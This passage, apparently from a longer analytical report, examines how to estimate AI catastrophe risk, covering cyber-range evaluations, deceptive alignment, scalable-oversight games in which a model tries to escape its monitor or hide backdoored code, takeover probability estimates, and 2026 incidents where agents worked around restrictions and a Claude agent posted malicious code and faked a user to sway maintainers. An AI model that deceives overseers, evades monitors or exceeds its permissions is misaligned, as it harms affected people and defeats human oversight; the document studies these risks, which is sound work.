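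The usual rules for expert evidence don't help much. Courts can discount a witness who has a stake in the outcome, but here the experts all have one, because they fear either for their careers or for their lives. Judges also consider whether anyone can test a scientific theory, but the decisive test of the theory in this case was the event the plaintiffs wanted to prevent.

RHIC raises a further difficulty because it belongs to the US government, which nobody can sue without its consent. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that the law on injury claims allows only compensation after harm has occurred, and exempts agencies' discretionary decisions. Federal agencies therefore judge the risks of their own experiments. They are stricter with private companies, where regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Johnson also notes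 that Brookhaven later upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

### Examining the assessors

Johnson proposes that judges, who cannot check the physics, should examine the people and institutions behind the safety argument. They would ask what the assessors stood to gain, how their community treats dissent, and how much the argument depends on personal judgement. Wishful thinking can more easily distort a long argument with many choices of data and assumptions than a simple sum like 2 + 2.

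Judges would also look at the assessors' record. The physicists' 1999 assurance about black holes lasted only two years. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating. The following year a pioneer of the evaporation theory cast doubt on it, and CERN commissioned the work that led to Giddings and Mangano's paper. Physicists kept giving new reasons for the same conclusion, which Johnson thinks could be a sign that they had decided the answer beforehand. The conclusion could also be true and have several good arguments in its favour.

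Johnson suggests comparing what experts say about their own field with what they say about others. The physicist Lisa Randall dismissed the danger from the LHC, yet wrote that the financial crisis happened because experts had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest. She admitted she was unsure how to reconcile the two views. They may still be consistent, because physicists have tested their theories far more thoroughly than economists have tested theirs.

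The proposal would give judges something they are good at assessing, but it has odd results. Complexity would count against a safety argument, although Giddings and Mangano's paper was complex partly because it did not rely on any one assumption. Nearly every expert on colliders has ties to CERN, so under this test judges would have reason to be sceptical of almost any assessment of collider safety.

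It also answers only part of the question. Evidence of bias justifies raising the probability that a safety argument is unsound, but it does not show how likely a disaster would be if the argument is unsound. The judge would then need a limit to compare the total risk with. Johnson remarks that an injunction would be easy to get if the LHC had broken a binding safety standard for accelerators, but no authority has ever set one.

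## Which of these arguments can be made for AI systems

A judge ruling on the LHC could at least ask physicists for a calculation, but someone assessing an AI hazard must first find out which kinds of argument are available. A good test case is an AI system that breaks into a well-defended computer network without human help. No publicly released model had shown the necessary ability at the start of 2026, but two had by December, so we can check how each argument would have held up.

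### A margin without a theory

The Los Alamos physicists could calculate how air would behave at temperatures nobody had reached. The same argument for AI would need a theory that predicts a planned model's abilities from its size and training. Developers can forecast fairly well how a larger model's average error in predicting text will fall, but nobody knows how to infer the model's abilities from that forecast.

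The nearest substitute is a capability evaluation in which a system performs well below the level needed to cause the harm. This result supports a low likelihood of harm only if the system would have passed had it had the ability, and if no later change, such as an update or better tools, raises its performance to that level.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that such a gap can be brief. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into unaided. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two models completed a harder range with stronger security. The designers had left a weak route for models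 to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs (a technical fault cut off a twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

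Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but no passwords, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. These conditions limit what the result implies for a real company, but they don't explain why Sol failed where its successors succeeded.

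An assessor who had run only Sol on Zero Energy in July would have found that it never got through. That finding would not have held for GPT-6 Astra, which appeared within three months. AISI's results from other tests of Astra were in the news by the end of September.

It would also have been hard to say how far short Sol fell, because a cyber range has no equivalent of LA-602's safety factor. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and Thesis9 reports its view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

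On smaller tasks the two generations looked much closer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests the security of AI models, gives average success rates on single challenges:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack tasks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
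| Zero Energy, completed runs (AISI) | 0% | 100% |

One possible reason for the jump in the last row is that an attack on a whole network has many steps, 32 in the case of The Last Ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a single mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete all 32 steps in about 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in about 72%. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the example exaggerates the effect, but a moderate improvement at each step can still turn almost certain failure into frequent success.

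A few failed runs are also weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. If Sol had failed 12 out of 12 attempts, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs with no successes, or roughly $500,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

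Even tests of the same model can support different conclusions. Irregular concluded that the abilities it had observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI found that the model could compromise a hardened network every time. The findings may both be correct, because the targets differed and AISI's had no defenders on duty. But an assessor who took Irregular's finding as evidence of a wide safety margin would have been badly misled.

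AISI saw the same pattern in its short hacking exercises. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level exercises, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. AISI separately warned that its results up to February 2026 did not predict whether open-weight models, which anyone can download, would repeat the jumps that came afterwards. A failed evaluation can justify a low likelihood estimate for the model tested, under the conditions of the test, but the estimate should be dated.

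### Records from weaker models

Even a long record of safe use can leave room for many serious failures once an AI system is widely used. Suppose a developer tries an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) on 10,000 tasks and sees no serious failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, customers who gave the agent a million tasks would see about 300 serious failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a serious failure.

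The calculation assumes that the customers' tasks resemble the trials, but some customers will want to cause harm and will choose the requests most likely to succeed. Trials of one model are also less independent than they look, because every copy has the same flaws. Someone who finds a request that defeats one copy can use it on all of them.

The safety record of earlier models sets no bound on the risk from a new model with a new ability. Later bombs like the one tested at Trinity repeated an experiment that had come out safely, but AI developers seldom do the same, because they build new models to do more than earlier ones.

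Even an update may change the result. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs on The Last Ones, up from three of ten for its predecessor. That difference alone could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes were divided between them by chance, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, an industrial control range that no earlier model had completed.

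Evidence carries over more safely from a stronger model to a weaker one. If a strong model with its safeguards off can't do something after many well-funded attempts, a weaker model probably can't either. Giddings and Mangano used the same kind of reasoning when they chose stars that would stop even the fastest black holes. But AI assessors usually worry about the next model, which is stronger than any available to test.

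Physicists who had no trials of their own collider looked for natural ones, such as cosmic ray collisions. The closest equivalent for AI is the attacks people have made on computer networks for decades, often with automated help. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match. The tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

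As with the Moon and RHIC, the argument depends on how closely the earlier trials match the new one. The older tools found flaws, while the Astra models planned and carried out an entire attack. Skilled human attackers can do that too, but they are scarce, expect to be paid and may fear prison, whereas a model can run in as many copies as someone will pay for. These differences make the new trial more dangerous than the earlier ones, so the earlier record doesn't provide a reassuring bound on the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim one. They acknowledge that the earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers bringing down large commercial websites, and expect some trouble this time.

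### Tests on a stand-in

For an AI hazard, a surrogate test like the polyoma experiments must use a system with at least as much of the feared ability as the real system will have. The simulated world must also let the harm happen in a form the testers can see.

AISI has run such tests for behaviour as well as for skill. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, without touching any real system. A positive result like this shows that the behaviour is possible, but the 29.2% rate would apply to real use only if real tasks gave the model the same incentives to attack, equally often.

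The main difference between most ranges and a real network is that the ranges have no active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that passive, vulnerable systems are no longer enough and that evaluations need such defenders. Irregular's figures suggest that adding them could matter a good deal. GPT-6 Astra was far better than Sol at breaking into systems but hardly better at avoiding detection, the skill that defenders would test. The gap between the two models might therefore be smaller on a defended version of Zero Energy.

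Other features of a test can hide a danger. Testers may give a model too little time or the wrong instructions, which is why AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as Thesis9 reports. They may also test one model at a time when several would be available in practice. RAND observed one model using progress that another had made on a target, which saved time and money.

Unlike the virologists who chose weakened bacteria for the polyoma test, AISI made the feared effect more likely to appear by switching off the safeguards, and the setup mistake also made it more likely. If the effect had still not appeared, that would have been fairly reassuring about the models tested. Since it did appear, the test leaves open how much of the danger remains when the safeguards are on.

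When the feared harm depends on a model's choices, testing raises a problem that the biologists never had. The model may respond to signs that it is in an experiment, whereas polyoma infects a mouse the same way in or out of one. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), as deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during evaluation and early use but causes harm once it has enough power. They note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and AI can help detect it.

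If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, repeating the test won't show how it behaves otherwise. Every result would have the same flaw, just as four engineering reviews all missed the fault in the LHC's magnets. Tests of skill are less vulnerable to this problem, at least when a model succeeds, because it can't display an ability it lacks. When it fails, it may be hiding an ability it has.

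### Safety levels for models

The biologists at Asilomar agreed on precautions, so they did not have to agree on a probability. AI developers have borrowed this approach. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which require stricter security and safeguards for more capable models and are loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sorts models by what they can do.

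OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its top category for cybersecurity, if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical". AISI considers that its later results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

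"Cannot rule out" is a conservative assumption, like those the Los Alamos physicists made about nitrogen. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who argues for the lower category.

A capability category such as "Critical" describes what a skilled user could do with a model if its safeguards were off. It is easily mistaken for an estimate of how likely anyone is to do it, which depends on who has access, how well the safeguards work and how well the targets are defended. A model rated "High" may carry a larger risk than one rated "Critical" if the first is available to everyone and the second is never released outside the company.

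The decision also comes later than in biology. The NIH committee could assign a containment level before an experiment, because researchers knew which genes they would put into which bacterium. A developer learns a model's level by testing the finished model, and by then any hazard already exists inside the company. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed precautions meant for this stage, including monitoring everything the model does, along with its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

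The nearest AI equivalent of NIH's limit for weakened bacteria, one survivor in 100 million, is the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests from people trying to get round its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of such requests in the company's cybersecurity tests, up from 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% got through, about 8.5 million times NIH's limit. At that rate, someone making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

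The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the requests in its tests were designed to defeat the safeguards, and refusals are not its only protection. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI vets people who want wider access and monitors approved users of its more permissive version. But the figures show why a developer can't treat refusal training as containment in the sense NIH meant. *E. coli* K-12 was weak in the gut regardless of anyone's intentions, while a model's refusals can be defeated by requests designed to get around them.

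The weakening is also easier to undo. Nielsen points out that once a developer releases a model openly, others can remove its guardrails by training it further. The Asilomar pause worked because everyone kept to it, but precautions at one AI company don't restrain models elsewhere. In 2025, open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's tests, and the institute has since measured narrower gaps. Strict containment of one model may therefore give defenders more time without much changing the long-run likelihood of harm.

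### What can be proved

Mathematical proof offers more certainty than any of this, but it used to take experts so long that few software projects attempted it. AI has made it much faster. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

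A proof checker tests the proofs the model writes, so nobody has to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the checker is a small program that people have verified, so a false proof has almost no chance of getting past it. Someone still has to decide whether the proved property is the one that matters.

The property that Claude's proofs establish is quite narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. Each proof shows that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, faulty chips or other ways of using the same libraries.

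Within those limits, the proof holds however capable the attacker is, whereas an argument based on a model's inability gets weaker with each new model. The calculation about insulin-producing bacteria similarly held even if the bacteria escaped. An assessor who can show that a target has no flaw of a certain kind can exclude from the estimate any attack that requires such a flaw, including attacks by future models.

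The same method can't yet show that a model will behave well. Even if a developer proved that the software running a model never crashes, the model could still write an attack for someone. Ruling that out would require a mathematical definition of which outputs are harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difficulty with an e-mail meant to trick an employee. Reading public profiles and writing a persuasive message are harmless in themselves. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and the model asked to write the message may have no information about the rest.

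### Incidents as early warnings

Feynman learned more from the eroded seals than from the Shuttle's 24 safe returns. AI developers also had near misses in 2026. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and two that came to light later: a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal.

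An assessor can begin to count small events like these. Incident reports give a minimum number, since some incidents escape notice and others go unreported. If a company notices one incident in five, 19 published cases would mean about 95 incidents. To calculate a frequency, an assessor would also need the company to publish how many tasks its agents carried out. LawAI finds important limits in the reporting duties under the EU's AI Act and wants regulators to interpret those duties broadly so that similar cases are reported.

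These counts can't simply be scaled up to estimate the probability of a disaster, because every incident so far has involved only abilities that the model already had. They are more useful for testing individual steps in a safety argument, as experiments with K-12 tested the steps in Stich's chain. Suppose a large disaster requires an agent to exceed its instructions, nobody to stop it in time, and the agent to have an ability that no system has yet shown. The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence about the first two. Agents did exceed their instructions, and Information Age reports that the Australian government learned of the June breach only in September.

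An assessor who had put each of those steps at 1 in 1,000 over a year of use would have to raise both figures sharply. Nearly all the remaining reassurance would then come from the model's lack of the ability. The problem of dependence between steps in Stich's chain also applies here, because a model that gained the ability might also be better at staying unnoticed.

### Whether harms will come gradually

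All of these comparisons depend on the historical cases being a fair model for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual comparison with nuclear weapons is wrong for accidents, and that nuclear power would be a better one. Governments raced to build weapons but not reactors, because a reactor accident does most of its damage near home and turns the public against the industry.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI disaster would begin with a single event like switching on a collider. Organisations adopt new technology in stages and give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order so literally that it ignored traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. On this view, small failures provide the evidence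 for estimating risk that seems to be missing when a hazard is unprecedented.

They accept that some risks can't be estimated. They argue that a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events or a precise model, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They recommend resilience instead, meaning preparations that limit the damage whatever causes it, such as better software security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Like the biologists' containment rules, these preparations let people act without agreeing on a probability, but unlike those rules they place few restrictions on researchers.

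The economy has so far behaved much as they predicted. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Thompson praises their essay highly, but he asks what happens if it is wrong and worries more than they do about misuse.

Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't need to wait for a company to reorganise its workflows. The hazard of AI break-ins therefore depends mainly on whether defenders can improve as quickly as attackers.

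Other critics dispute that a gradual start implies a gradual future. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects could arrive slowly at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will invalidate every calculation of what AI cannot do. The record of Zero Energy doesn't establish this forecast, but it does support the weaker claim that conclusions about what AI cannot do go out of date within months.

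The AI Futures Project also disputes how Narayanan and Kapoor treat "speculative" risks, which include catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions on a huge scale. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter. By this definition, the ignition of the atmosphere was a speculative risk in 1942. Calling a risk speculative describes the kind of uncertainty, not the size of the probability. In both cases, that uncertainty was a reason to investigate quickly.

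Whether people correct a harm also depends on who suffers from it and when. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when failures are immediate and obvious to customers. Over 50 years, airline deaths per passenger fell by a factor of about 50. People were much slower to correct the harms from asbestos, which took decades to appear, and from pollution, which falls on third parties. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the failure is immediate and obvious to the customer, as it is in an airline crash. A model that behaves well until it has more power would give its owners nothing to correct before then, so in that case the argument for gradual learning depends on whether they can detect deception by other means.

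Even when a failure is visible, people have to learn from it before the next model makes the lesson obsolete. News of the June breach took about three months to reach the Australian government. OpenAI took less time than that to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which could break into the same network at well under half the cost.

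## Published probabilities for AI disasters, and how to bound one hazard

AI researchers have no trials to count and no theory from which to calculate the probability of a disaster, but many publish estimates, which range from almost zero to 99.99%. Before using an estimate, an assessor needs to know which event it refers to, what it was based on, and whether another team with the same evidence would get a similar answer.

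### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark told The Guardian that he had done calculations like Arthur Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that a very capable AI escapes human control.

The method comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Tegmark wrote with three students at MIT. The paper studies a plan for controlling AI systems that are too capable for people to check. A trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one. Once people can trust the stronger one, it supervises the next, and so on.

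Language models played four games against each other in a study of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In each game, a "Houdini" tried to get away with something and a "Guard" tried to prevent it.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly killing them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges which is right.
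- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out.

Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, then

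P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini therefore wins about one time in 11. For each game, the researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by the public ranking Chatbot Arena. They fitted lines to the results and extended them to stronger models.

The plan works only if every step of the ladder succeeds, so the paper multiplies the Guard's chances at each step and finds the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance of success. For a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, that chance was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The failure rate in the last two games is therefore about 90%, which matches the figure Tegmark gave The Guardian. But the paper treats the games as simple stand-ins and leaves estimating the constant to future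 work with more realistic ones.

Getting from these games to a 90% chance of losing control takes several more premises:

1. The AI tries to escape. The Houdinis tried because their instructions told them to. If only half of all such systems would try, 90% becomes 45%.
2. The gap is 400 points. The success rates fall further for stronger systems, and the games give no information about how far ahead a superintelligent system would be.
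3. The fitted lines stay straight. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked, and the flaws in those programs were no harder to spot. That advantage should level off once nearly all the programs work, but the extrapolation assumes it doesn't.
4. Winning the game resembles escaping in reality. The Wargames result depends on a language model's sense of a plausible story. In 12% of the transcripts, the narrator brought in the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate.
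5. Developers have no other protection, and one failure is enough to lose control for good.

The 51.7% for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, since a judge who picked answers at random would be right half the time.

Another team that repeated the games with the same models would probably get similar ratings. If it chose other games or another gap, it could get a very different constant, since even these four games give failure rates from 48% to 91%. The 90% is best read as the result of two games under stated assumptions. That is still an improvement on Compton's three in a million, because a critic can rerun the games or reject a premise. (The paper misquotes Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, which is ten times too high.)

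Engels and colleagues point out that risk accumulates with repetition. If each new generation of AI carries a probability p that humans lose control, the chance of still having control after n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk that seems tolerable for one generation may therefore be too high over several. At 10% per generation, the chance of still having control falls below one half after seven generations.

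### Surveys and personal estimates

A survey measures what people believe, and the answers depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power gave a median answer of 5%. Other participants were asked how likely it was that *people's inability to control AI* would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely.

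The choice of experts matters at least as much. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and hardly changed their estimates. The specialists' estimate may be higher because they know more about AI, or because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. A record of predicting elections and wars doesn't show which group is better at judging an event with no precedent.

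In a later pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters considered a closer question that is easier to check, whether AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. By October 2026 one leading company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although that is a different measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up this work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

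Individual estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people are estimating different things, because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has given 10% to 20% and says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

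Most of these figures were published without a calculation, so nobody could reproduce them. They are evidence that informed people disagree by several orders of magnitude, so an assessor who copies one into a risk register is mainly choosing whom to believe.

### Christiano's "more like 10%"

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. His warning drew more attention than most. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that September.

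According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in this sense is not the same as extinction.

In a podcast published on 16 November, an OpenAI board member, speaking as a private citizen, said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the risk significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He also thinks there is perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if AI companies do not slow down.

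If only a superintelligent system could take over, a 10% risk of takeover and a one-third chance of superintelligence imply that a superintelligent system would take over about 30% of the time. A critic can dispute the one-third and the 30% separately. Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, which are evidence that superintelligence might come soon but have much less bearing on the 30%.

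An incident he described in Toronto is more relevant evidence for that. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When the project's maintainers blocked it, it created a fake user to help persuade them. The incident shows that a model may deceive people to finish a task, but not how often a far more capable model would seize power.

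EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate of a roughly 50% chance of AI takeover within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. A steady risk of 10% a year would come to only 27% over the same period. The difference could reflect the assumption that companies do not act, as well as a risk that rises as models improve.

Greenblatt, who studies the same dangers at Redwood Research, puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at 35% to 40%, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). If the risk were constant over those 14 years, it would be 3% to 4% a year, well below Christiano's figure for the next year. But Greenblatt does not expect AI to fully automate AI research until about 2030, so the disagreement could be largely about timing.

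Headlines and summaries also made Christiano's estimate sound more precise than it was. He had said that 10% was closer to correct than 1%, which is a choice between two orders of magnitude. Within two days, they were reporting that he had assigned a 10% chance.

### "Very low", "low" and what they rest on

AI companies that publish risk reports usually describe the risk in words rather than numbers. For example, in October 2025 *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of catastrophic misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic called it "very low but not negligible", and in April, after building Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised this to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to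 release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A reader can tell that the risk rose between February and August, but not whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold.

The August assessment divides the misalignment risk into parts, much as Stich divided an epidemic into steps. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and whether the company would stop it in time. It describes most of these factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied like numbers to estimate the overall risk.

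Many of the parts also assume that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, and because of this assumption it takes that as evidence that there is none. If the assumption is false, several of the "low" ratings lose support at once.

A model's actions can go unnoticed, even if it hides nothing, when nobody is checking. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that by Anthropic's own account one incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The transcripts contained the model's reasoning, including its correct remark that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. An assessor who claims "we would have noticed" should therefore also record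 who was reading the transcripts.

Anthropic has already had to revise one risk rating because its original argument relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. The filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic hadn't noticed this when it published its February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the later report, says that the company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". No new model or discovery had changed the risk.

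### A survey that could not support its conclusion

In February 2026 Anthropic also judged that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating scientific research was "very low". METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

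Sixteen people who all tick "below 50%" could each mean 1% or 49%, so their answers can't support calling the probability "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey had other problems. Its introduction told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling out a higher safety level. Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic followed up only with them. It reported afterwards that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but rechecking just the alarming answers could shift the result only toward lower risk.

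METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The rating was probably right, but the published argument for it was inadequate, and readers could not tell that from the rating alone.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI help doubles the pace of improvement in AI. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and added that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from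 one of the company's own indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", so the public wording had understated the acceleration.

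METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. A second team could easily have estimated 1.3 or 3.

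With that much uncertainty, nobody could say confidently which side of the threshold the company was on. Likelihood categories have the same problem near their boundaries. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, placing it just below a boundary tells the reader very little unless the range appears beside it.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the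 later one concerns where the research is heading.

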